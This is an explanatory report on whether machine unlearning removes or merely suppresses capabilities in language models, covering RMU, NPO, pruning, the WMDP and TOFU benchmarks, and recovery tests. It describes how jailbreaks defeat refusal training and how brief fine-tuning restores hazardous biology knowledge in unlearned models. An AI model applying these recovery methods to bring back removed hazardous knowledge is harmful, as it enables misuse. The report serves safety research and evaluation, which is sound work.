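# Does unlearning remove capabilities from language models or only suppress them? Evidence from pruning and fine-tuning recovery tests

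## What does it mean to remove a capability from a language model?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills while keeping the rest. It began as a response to privacy law, for fairly small models that classify images or records. Most work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which developers train to predict the next word in text from a sizeable part of the public internet. Nobody chooses which facts a model learns, so it can end up containing somebody's home address, long passages of a novel, or laboratory knowledge that its developer doesn't want to share. Training a new model without the offending documents would solve the problem but costs far too much to do on request, so unlearning serves as a cheaper substitute.

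Researchers disagree about whether the substitute works. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to mid-2026, treats it as an open question whether current methods remove knowledge from a model or only stop the model from expressing it under ordinary prompting. Knowing roughly where a model stores its knowledge helps explain why the question is still open.

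### The parts of a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Billions of numbers called weights determine its behaviour. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they stay constant. They are grouped into a few dozen layers, which process the text in order. Each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers for every token. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular input are called activations.

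A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum, and sends the result onward through another set of weights. Most neurons output a value at or near zero for most inputs.

Shankar and colleagues describe knowledge in a language model as spread over many weights and entangled with other knowledge, so changing the weights behind one fact can disturb unrelated ones. This is the main reason nobody can look up a fact in a model and delete it, as they could in a table.

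Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes the weights a little at a time. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a version that trains fewer parameters. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on for each chosen weight matrix, replacing $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices with few entries. People who adapt someone else's model on modest hardware often use it. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses LoRA add-ons for unlearning. Both kinds of fine-tuning can be used to unlearn an ability and, afterwards, to bring it back.

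### Why developers want removal, and what open weights change

Privacy was the original motive for unlearning. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted, which is difficult once a model has memorised it. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private individual who appears in one Wikipedia article and wants a model to stop answering questions about them. According to Shankar and colleagues, Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT in 2023 on the basis of this right, and OpenAI then built a way for users to request erasure. Copyright is a similar problem, because a model can reproduce text from books it has memorised. *TOFU* describes an early attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels, which looked promising until other researchers showed that the model still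 held some of the information.

The highest-stakes reason for unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge. Developers normally train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is safer than refusal training because a jailbroken model can't reveal knowledge it lacks. This argument is sound if unlearning removes the knowledge from the weights, but if it only makes the model bad at retrieving that knowledge, an unlearned model has much the same weakness as one trained to refuse.

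How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. When a company keeps them on its own servers, outsiders can only send prompts or use any fine-tuning service the company offers, and the company can run unlearning last, just before it deploys the model. Li and colleagues rely on this when they leave fine-tuning after unlearning out of their threat model. When a developer publishes the weights ("open weights"), anyone can download the model, read its activations, edit it and fine-tune it as much as they like, and no one can recall it. Li and colleagues say that their method does not address relearning in open models.

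Shankar and colleagues think the depth of removal should depend on the threat. For copyrighted text, they think it is enough for the model to stop producing the passage, because the harm comes from the output. For hazardous knowledge, they think the model must be equivalent to one that never had it. They place personal data in between. Maini and colleagues set a stricter standard for personal data, requiring that nobody can tell the model apart from one that never saw the data.

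### Fine-tuning a model to forget

All of the methods start from the original model and produce an unlearned model, and nearly all use two collections of text. The forget set holds the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set represents what the model must keep. As a harmless example for all of the methods, suppose a model has learned that Carmen Montenegro, an author GPT-4 invented, writes historical fiction, and the developer wants the model to lose this knowledge.

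Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training moves the weights in small steps that lower the prediction loss

$$L(D,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

the average over a dataset $D$ of how surprising the model finds the correct text. An answer with probability 0.9 adds a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 a loss of about 4.6.

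Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set $D_F$. It minimises

$$L_{GA}(\theta) = -L(D_F,\theta),$$

which pushes the probability of "historical fiction" down wherever the question concerns Montenegro. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed it as a privacy measure and reported little or no loss of general ability in larger models. The intuition is that if descending on a text taught it to the model, ascending should un-teach it. Shankar and colleagues reject the intuition: ascent does not retrace the path that training took, it starts a new one, and the new one leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

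Gradient ascent is also unstable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that it soon reduces a model's general usefulness to zero and turns its output to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. They attribute this to the size of the updates. In a simple classifier, the update to the weights for the correct answer is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives that answer. At $p = 0.9$ the update is a tenth of its maximum size, and as $p$ approaches zero it grows to nearly the maximum and stays there. The method therefore makes its largest updates when the model already gives the answer almost no probability, and nothing in the loss stops it.

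Gradient difference adds a counterweight, ordinary training on the retain set $D_R$:

$$L_{diff}(\theta) = -L(D_F,\theta) + L(D_R,\theta).$$

Maini and colleagues draw one retain example for every forget example, so compute grows only with the amount to be forgotten. In their comparisons, methods with a retain set did better than those without. The ascent term remains unbounded, though, and *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* still found a serious loss of general ability with it. A related method drops ascent and trains the model to answer the forget-set questions with some version of "I do not know". This is close to suppression by design, since it teaches a new reply without directly targeting the old fact.

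Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' repair. They took a method that fine-tunes models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected half:

$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how quickly the gradient shrinks as the model unlearns an example. With $r = \pi_\theta/\pi_{ref}$, the NPO gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$, so the factor is 1 and the two methods take the same step. With $\beta = 1$, once the answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the factor is about 0.02 and that example contributes almost nothing to the update. As $\beta$ approaches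 zero, the factor approaches 1 for every $r$, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues combined this with a retain loss and got the first reasonable results on forgetting half of a dataset, while older methods struggled to forget a tenth. A weakness of the method is that any probability the exact answer loses goes to other text, because probabilities must add up to one. Shankar and colleagues report that much of it goes to paraphrases, so a model that no longer produces "historical fiction" may still produce "novels set in the past".

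### Scrambling activations and cutting neurons

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, ignores the model's answers and works on its activations. Li and colleagues pick one layer, $\ell$, and draw a random vector $\mathbf{u}$, which stays fixed throughout. For text from the forget set, RMU fine-tunes the model until its activations at that layer come close to a scaled-up copy of $\mathbf{u}$:

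$$L_{forget} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\left\lVert M_{new}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert^2\right],$$

where $M_{new}(t)$ is the activation of the model in training at token $t$, $|x|$ is the number of tokens, and $c$ sets the scale. For retain text it holds the activations to those of the original, frozen model:

$$L_{retain} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\left\lVert M_{new}(t) - M_{orig}(t)\right\rVert^2\right].$$

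The full loss is $L_{forget} + \alpha L_{retain}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain loss. Li and colleagues argue that the method works because large, meaningless activations in an early layer are hard for later layers to process. They change the weights of only three layers, $\ell-2$ to $\ell$, which saves memory and leaves most of the network unchanged.

For biology, they used research papers as the forget set and also assembled a retain set of harmless biology. RMU did better with general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They explain this by saying that retain data too close to the forget data makes the model relearn what it is losing.

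Pruning takes a more literal approach: find the neurons that the unwanted skill depends on and set them to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, start from the observation that a neuron's usual output is zero, and treat any departure from zero as a sign that the neuron is contributing something. Their standard measure of a neuron's importance to a dataset is its average absolute activation,

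$$I_{abs}(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}|z_n(d)|,$$

with $z_n(d)$ the activation of neuron $n$ on input $d$. They also tried the share of inputs with a positive activation, the root mean square and the standard deviation, and found that the choice sometimes hardly mattered and sometimes mattered a good deal. Each neuron then gets a score,

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_F,n)}{I(D_R,n) + \epsilon},$$

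where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that is busy on the forget set and idle on the retain set scores high and goes first. Pruning it means setting its input weights, its bias and its output weights to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots remove 2% of the neurons at a time and recompute the scores after each cut, because when one part of a network disappears another part sometimes takes over its job.

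One test tried to remove programming ability while preserving performance on general text. In the largest OPT model (a family of open models from Meta), reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. When accuracy on general text fell by only 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, which is expected if related skills share neurons.

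### The yardsticks, and RMU's first results

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, WMDP, to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry (an earlier draft, which calls RMU by its former name, CUT, has 4,157). Experts wrote questions about knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or a precursor to it, and removed any they judged sensitive. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to release, and found that models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. They say a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge for misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous,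 since it may be unable to combine what it knows.

MMLU, an older four-option test covering dozens of school and university subjects, is the check on general ability. A method that lowers WMDP scores by damaging the model as a whole will lower MMLU scores too.

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models in two areas, biology and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after RMU.

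| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU was a large step in 2024. The best of three rival methods on Zephyr-7B lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions only to 43.8%, and it also lowered MMLU accuracy to 51.2%. RMU's MMLU average does not show all the damage, because the model also lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. Researchers still use RMU as a baseline, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a newer method that scores lower on WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU than RMU on two small models.

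Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off a model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, but after 2,500 steps it had drawn only gibberish from the unlearned model. Both results count in RMU's favour. However, the gibberish looks more like interference with a working system than missing knowledge, because a model that had never studied the subject would presumably give a fluent wrong answer. RMU's forget loss trains for this kind of interference. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* objects more generally that resistance to known jailbreaks lasts only until somebody finds a new one, so it cannot establish that the information is gone.

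Another limitation of WMDP is that nobody knows what a model trained without the hazardous documents would score. Maini and colleagues designed TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, to allow comparison with a model that never saw the data to be forgotten. The dataset contains 200 invented authors, including Carmen Montenegro, with 20 questions and answers each. Since none of them exists, no model can have learned about them in its original training. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). The reference is a second model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning methods.

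TOFU measures forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with the reference model. For each forget-set question, it divides the average probability of several false answers (such as that Montenegro writes romance) by the probability of a reworded true one. The ratio is low for a model that has learned about the author and higher for one that has not. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the two models, and its p-value is the "forget quality". A high value means that the test found no significant difference between the two sets of ratios. A separate score for general usefulness combines results on the other invented authors, real authors and world facts.

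Maini and colleagues tested four simple methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, and none passed the usual threshold of 0.05 on the smallest forget set. Some passed on larger sets, but the resulting models were nearly useless. TOFU controls what the model learns by adding the facts through a few rounds of fine-tuning just before the experimenter tries to remove them, but it is not obvious that knowledge learned from thousands of documents during the model's original training would behave the same way.

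### Suppression, removal and the recovered share

Suppression, or shallow removal, means that an ability no longer shows in ordinary use but the weights still hold the information it needs. Removal, or deep removal, means that the weights no longer hold that information, so the model can regain the ability no more easily than one that never learned it. Between these two ends of a scale, Shankar and colleagues describe a middle region, where the model's internal representation of the material is weaker but still there. RMU may belong in this region. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* reports that clearing the junk out of an RMU model's activations brought back much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge.

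Removal is defined by comparison with what this report calls the never-trained model, a model trained in the same way but without the forget data $D_F$. If $A$ is the training procedure and $D$ is the full training data, the unlearned model should be as close as possible to $A(D \setminus D_F)$. In TOFU, making the never-trained model takes little compute. For hazardous knowledge, it would take a new pretraining run (the long first stage of training) without the dangerous documents.

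A model that was never trained on the target material can still score above zero. Before Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on invented authors, its answers had an overlap score of 0.36 with the true ones, presumably because biographies resemble one another and some guesses are right. After fine-tuning, the score was 0.98. An unlearning method that pushes the score far below 0.36 has gone too far, because a model needs some information about which answer is right to avoid it more reliably than chance. By the same reasoning, 25%, the score expected from guessing, may be the wrong target on WMDP, since a model never trained on the target material could do better using good general knowledge of biology.

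Even after information is removed from its weights, a model can read that information in a document pasted into the prompt, and a capable model may work it out again from what it still knows. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* leaves both problems to other safeguards, such as monitoring. It also argues that skills differ less from facts than they seem to, because writing Python depends on knowing Python's syntax, which a developer could in principle remove.

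Nobody can inspect weights and see whether a fact is in them, so researchers use recovery tests, procedures that try to bring the lost ability back. Most rely on relearning, which is fine-tuning that restores the ability, often in a surprisingly short time. Studies report the outcome in different units, and a common one makes them easier to compare. The recovered share is

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{S_{after} - S_{unlearned}}{S_{original} - S_{unlearned}},$$

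where $S_{original}$, $S_{unlearned}$ and $S_{after}$ are the scores of the original model, of the unlearned model, and of the unlearned model after the recovery attempt. Suppose a model answers 80% of a quiz on the dates of historical events, 30% after unlearning, and 70% after an hour of fine-tuning. The recovered share is $(70-30)/(80-30) = 0.8$.

That figure alone doesn't show whether the dates were still in the weights, because the model could also have learned them during the hour of fine-tuning. If a model never trained on the dates also starts at 30% and reaches 45% after the same hour, new learning accounts for $15/50 = 0.3$ of the 0.8, and the other 0.5 needs a different explanation. If that model also reaches 70%, the unlearned model had no advantage over it.

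## Does a pruned model regain what was cut out?

Pruning seems the method most likely to remove something permanently, because a deleted neuron can't contribute anything. Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesise that methods like theirs are more likely to eradicate an unwanted behaviour than to cover it up. They suggest testing this by counting how many steps of retraining a model needs to regain its original performance on the forget set, but they did not do so because retraining language models is costly. Their results therefore show how much ability a model loses when pruned, and the evidence on whether that ability comes back is from other, mostly smaller, experiments.

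### Selective pruning as unlearning

Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove toxic language as well as programming ability. They cut 6.5% of the neurons in the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, from GPT2-Large, a 774-million-parameter model. The share of its generated comments that were toxic fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, and its predictions of ordinary text became only slightly worse. In Llama-2-7B they cut 0.5% of the attention neurons and 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons, which process each token separately. Toxic comments fell from 1.5% to none, and the MMLU score fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

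They came closest to testing removal with an image classifier. They pruned it until it no longer recognised rockets, then compared it with published results for a classifier that other researchers had trained from scratch without rocket pictures. The pruned classifier scored 89.4% on the remaining classes and the one trained without rockets scored 90.1%, and both scored 0% on rockets. An attack that tries to tell whether the rocket pictures were in the training data scored 98.6 against the original classifier, 3.8 against the pruned one and 3.2 against the one trained without rockets. These results are close to the definition of removal, but accuracy and attacks of this kind depend on a classifier's outputs. A classifier that kept every visual feature of a rocket and lost only the link from those features to the label could pass these tests too.

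How selectively pruning removes a skill also depends on the model. In OPT-1.3B, pruning feed-forward neurons produced a gap of up to 59.6 points between the accuracy lost on code and on general text, while pruning attention neurons produced a gap of 28.4 points. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap was about 46 points for both types of neuron. OPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and Pythia was not. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout makes neurons more specialised.

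Researchers still use pruning for unlearning. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues) extends it to models that handle images as well as text. However, a limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that prunes a skill out of a larger language model and then retrains the model to see whether the skill returns. The nearest result concerns a skill that the researchers wanted to keep. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), pruning Llama-3.2-1B and then training the remaining network on Python documents produced a Python specialist much more efficiently than training a new model from scratch. The pruning presumably spared what Python needs, so this result doesn't show how a model would recover a skill that someone had deliberately cut out.

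### Cutting out place names

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, by Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), is the most direct test of relearning after pruning. They used three small models: DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. They give GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but their layer-by-layer results cover only 12 layers, which fits the smallest version of GPT-2, a model less than a tenth of that size.

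Lo and colleagues fine-tuned each model for three epochs (passes through the training data) on named-entity recognition, which means marking the words in a sentence that name a person, a place, an organisation or something else. In "Ada Lovelace visited Turin", a model should mark "Turin" as a place. The English training data was CoNLL-2003, a standard set of labelled news text with 14,987 sentences and 7,140 place names.

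To find the neurons that represent places, they used other sentences in which every token carries a label for its concept. They averaged each neuron's activation over place names, and separately over all other tokens, and ranked the neurons by

$$r = \left|\,q(\text{place}) - q(\text{other})\,\right|,$$

where $q$ is the average activation. A neuron that averages 2.0 on place names and 0.3 elsewhere gets a score of 1.7. So does a neuron that averages 0.3 on place names and 2.0 elsewhere, which means that the ranking also picks out neurons that go quiet at place names. Lo and colleagues set the weights of the top half of all the neurons to zero. Then they trained the model again, with the same settings as before, for up to eight epochs.

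Lo and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the names and makes few false identifications. The table gives average scores over three runs for all four kinds of name together. For comparison, they also cut the same number of randomly chosen neurons from DistilGPT2.

| Model and neurons cut | Before pruning | After pruning | 2 epochs of retraining | 8 epochs of retraining |
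|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Pruning removed almost all of DistilBERT's performance, and two epochs of fine-tuning restored nearly all of it, a recovered share of 0.98. In a single run scored only on place names, F1 fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and returned to 0.941, also a recovered share of 0.98. The fall and recovery were about as large when Lo and colleagues pruned the neurons for person names instead.

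I don't think these numbers show that the knowledge survived the cut.

Lo and colleagues retrained the pruned model on the same labelled sentences that had taught it the task, and the unpruned model had needed only three epochs of them. Getting back to 0.915 in two epochs is therefore not obviously faster than learning from the beginning. A useful control would be to prune a DistilBERT in the same way before it saw any labels, then train it for two epochs.

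The pruning also wasn't selective. DistilBERT's score for all four kinds of name fell about as far as its score for places, so the whole task was destroyed. The experiment shows that half of a network can learn to do the job of the whole, which is a reason to doubt that pruning is permanent. It is less informative about selective pruning that removes one skill and leaves related skills intact.

The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Removing the half of the neurons ranked as most important for places lowered F1 by only 0.049, while removing a random half lowered it by 0.224. If the ranking had found the neurons that the task depends on, the random cut should have done less damage. Lo and colleagues treat the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that recovery from concept pruning is special, but the randomly pruned model also had much more F1 to regain. DistilGPT2 also ended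 well above its original score, with a recovered share of 2.5 after eight epochs, probably because the original model had not finished learning after three epochs. An unpruned model trained for eight more epochs would have been a fairer comparison.

### Where the concept reappeared

Lo and colleagues also used two measures to identify which neurons took over the lost concept. One of them, saliency, sorts all the neurons by the score $r$, divides them into groups of 100, and gives each group a value between 0 and 1 by position. A saliency of 1 means that a neuron is among the 100 most responsive to place names. Because saliency is a rank, some neurons score close to 1 in any model, however weakly it represents places. Saliency can show where in a network a concept is strongest, but only the F1 scores show that the ability came back.

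In the original DistilBERT, 22.1% of the neurons with saliency above 0.5 were in the last layer and 13.5% were in layer 4. After pruning and retraining, the last layer had 9.0% and layer 4 had 20.1%. Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers. Some of this shift follows from the design, because pruning removed the most from the late layers, although Lo and colleagues adjust for the number of neurons left in each layer. In GPT-2, the concept spread fairly evenly over the network.

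For DistilGPT2, the paper reports a similar move, from the last layer to the one before it, but its figures conflict. In the place-name experiment, the last layer's share of the salient neurons falls from 25.8% in the unpruned model to 7.8% after retraining. In the random-pruning experiment, the share rises from 7.0% to 28.3%, though the unpruned model should be much the same in both experiments. One of the two sets of figures seems to have its columns swapped. Until this is resolved, the evidence for relocation comes mainly from DistilBERT.

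The second measure, similarity, compares what a neuron responded to before pruning with what it responds to after retraining. For each neuron, Lo and colleagues found the five tokens that accounted for most of the variation in its activation at each point. They converted these tokens to word vectors, lists of numbers that are close together for words with related meanings. They then averaged the vectors at each point and took the cosine of the angle between the two averages, counting a value above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

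One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top five included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight epochs they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". The neuron had therefore picked up something close to the pruned concept of place names while still responding to some of its original words, though most of the new words are adjectives of nationality or region.

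Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons like this one were "primed", meaning that they already represented something close to the pruned concept and could easily take it over. In DistilBERT, neurons that ended up with high saliency for places tended to have high similarity scores. But in the experiment on person names, average similarity after eight epochs was only 0.107 in layer 5 and 0.043 in layer 6, the two layers where person names were most salient. On average, the neurons there had changed to respond to quite different words. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link. If priming is real, it would explain why pruning every neuron that responds strongly to a topic is not enough, since neurons for related topics can take over that topic.

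### Self-repair needs no retraining

Relearning changes a model's weights, whereas in self-repair one part of a network immediately compensates for the loss of another while the remaining weights stay unchanged. Pochinkov and Schoots mention self-repair as a reason to prune in small steps, and credit the finding to a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues, who call it the hydra effect.

A pruned model can still give an answer after the neuron that produced it is deleted, even without further training. Suppose two neurons can both raise the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The first does so whenever the question comes up, but the second does so only when its input doesn't already point to "Paris". In the intact model the second neuron stays inactive, so a researcher who ranks neurons by activity will leave it in place. Once the first neuron is deleted, the second neuron's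 input no longer points to "Paris", so it activates and raises the probability of the answer, though its own weights haven't changed.

Self-repair already affects the score measured straight after pruning, so it makes a cut look less effective than its size would suggest. Relearning can only affect the score after retraining. If an ability survives a cut through self-repair, the remaining weights must already have held the information, because the model has had no further training. After retraining, new learning could always explain a recovered ability.

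DistilBERT's fall to 0.034 shows that self-repair did very little for it, so its recovery came from the retraining. DistilGPT2's small loss could be due to self-repair, or the ranking may have chosen neurons that the model hardly used. Lo and colleagues' measurements can't separate these explanations. Pochinkov and Schoots recompute each neuron's importance after every small cut, which should catch backup neurons as they become active. They found this only slightly better than making the whole cut at once, which is weak evidence that backups were not a large problem for the skills they removed.

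### Pruning that brings an ability back

If part of a network suppresses an ability that the model still has, deleting the right neurons should restore that ability. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used this test to study what fine-tuning does to a model's existing abilities. They mostly worked with artificial tasks, so they knew exactly which abilities the models started with.

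In their main experiment, they trained a small model on random strings of letters, with tasks such as counting the letter "a". Then they fine-tuned it to count "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one, without learning to count "b". When "b" had been rare in the original training and this shortcut was available, the fine-tuned model soon did badly at counting "a", as if it had lost the ability.

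Jain and colleagues argue that the model had only learned a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of an ability that is still there. Here the wrapper is the step that adds one. They looked for the neurons whose removal would most improve the counting of "a". In models fine-tuned with a small learning rate (the size of each training step), removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the new one worse. They could also still decode the number of "a"s from activations in the middle of the network using linear probes.

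Choosing which neurons to delete seems unlikely to have created the ability to count letters in arbitrary strings. Jain and colleagues used the old task to choose them, which could be considered a kind of training, and this would be a serious worry if they had deleted many neurons. But they deleted at most 15, and a choice of so few carries very little information.

They also tested recovery by retraining, which they call reverse fine-tuning, and compared the results with a control model that had learned to count "b" in its original training and then had to learn to count "a". The control needed about 4,500 training steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only with the larger of two learning rates. Fine-tuned models that had seen plenty of "b"s in their original training regained the ability to count "a" in 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had rarely seen "b", where the wrapper showed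 up, took about 3,000. Both groups were faster than the control, but the advantage was much smaller for the models that had seemed to lose the ability.

A second set of experiments used small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then retrained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had not been trained on any stories with a twist before the same retraining. The table shows the percentage of generated stories with a twist, as judged by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, for the one suppression method whose models began retraining at the same level as the control.

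| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, larger learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists suppressed, smaller learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

At the start, the suppressed models and the control could not be told apart by counting twists. A gap appeared after 30 steps and was wide after 300, but by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. A recovery test that reported only the last column would therefore find no difference between a model whose ability was suppressed and one that never had it. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. The training loss is firmer evidence of a difference, because within 30 to 300 steps it fell to a level in the suppressed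 models that the controls never reached.

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying abilities, though probes did worse at reading the number of "a"s when the learning rate was larger and "b" was rare in the original training. They also used ordinary fine-tuning, on a new task or on stories without the unwanted feature. Gradient ascent and RMU train the model directly against the forget set, and could do more damage to the underlying abilities.

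*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a test that applies the same idea to unlearned models. The test scores each neuron's influence on the unlearning and on general text, then deletes the neurons that rank in the top few percent for unlearning but not for general text. It tries 25 combinations of cut-offs and reports the highest resulting WMDP accuracy, which is appropriate for a worst-case test. The test requires the weights from before unlearning. An attacker who had those weights would not need to recover anything, so this version is mainly useful to developers and auditors.

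### What small models and narrow tasks can show

The experiments that retrained a pruned language model to recover a lost ability used models far smaller than the 7-billion- to 34-billion-parameter models on which Li and colleagues tested RMU. Lo and colleagues expect their findings to generalise, but acknowledge that models of other sizes and designs may recover differently. A larger network has more spare neurons that could take over a lost function. But Pochinkov and Schoots found that selective pruning works less well on smaller models, so it might remove more of what a skill depends on in a large one. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is stronger.

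The choice of task matters at least as much. Recognising place names is a general skill that a model can practise on some names and apply to others, helped by capital letters and by context such as "visited" or "the city of". Retraining on 7,140 place names is therefore bound to help with new ones, whatever pruning left behind. But if a model has lost an isolated fact, such as that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, training on what other invented authors write gives it no way to work out her genre. If it recovers the fact after such training, the fact must still have been in the weights. A test on place names can't give this kind of evidence, even in a very large model.

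With small models, it takes little compute to train a control model that was never trained on the ability being tested. Because Jain and colleagues had such controls, their results are good evidence that fine-tuning can leave an ability intact under a thin wrapper, and that a few deletions can expose it. The results don't show how often this happens when a developer unlearns thousands of related facts in a model trained on much of the internet.

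## How quickly does an unlearned model recover, and from what training data?

In studies of models with around 7 billion parameters, recovery depends on the retraining text. Retraining on the forget set normally restores an ability fastest, but it may also teach the model the ability again, which text without the answers can't do.

### Retraining on the forget set

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether unlearned models are any harder to restore than models trained to refuse. They used three versions of Zephyr-7B: the RMU version that Li and colleagues had published, an NPO version they made themselves with an added retain loss, and a version they made with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues adapted to make NPO. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.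 Here the preferred answer to a question about hazardous biology was a refusal, and the rejected answer was the correct one. They scored each model on WMDP by which of the four options it gave the highest probability, so a refusal couldn't hide knowledge that remained in the model.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The original model scored 64.4 on WMDP's biology questions and 58.1 on MMLU.

| Method | WMDP biology, before retraining | After 5 forget-set examples | After 10 retain-set examples | MMLU, before retraining |
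|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 49.7 |

Training on five examples from the forget set gave recovered shares of 0.94 for RMU, 0.81 for DPO and 0.51 for NPO. These are the best results Łucki and colleagues got with five examples, so a typical run may do somewhat worse. For RMU, the examples were abstracts of biology papers, and the model went from about 380 to about 790 right answers on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Five abstracts can't contain the answers to 400 questions, so nearly all of the gain must come from information already in the model. Some of that information may be general biology, which RMU had also disrupted.

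NPO resisted recovery best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. The NPO model had also lost six points on MMLU, and fine-tuning on five examples might not repair such general damage. But general damage can't be the whole explanation, because the DPO model had lost even more on MMLU and still recovered further on WMDP. Results on the cybersecurity questions look similar, with the RMU model rising from 27.7% to 41.7%, close to the original model's 42.6%. These results are weaker evidence because the original model scored not far above guessing.

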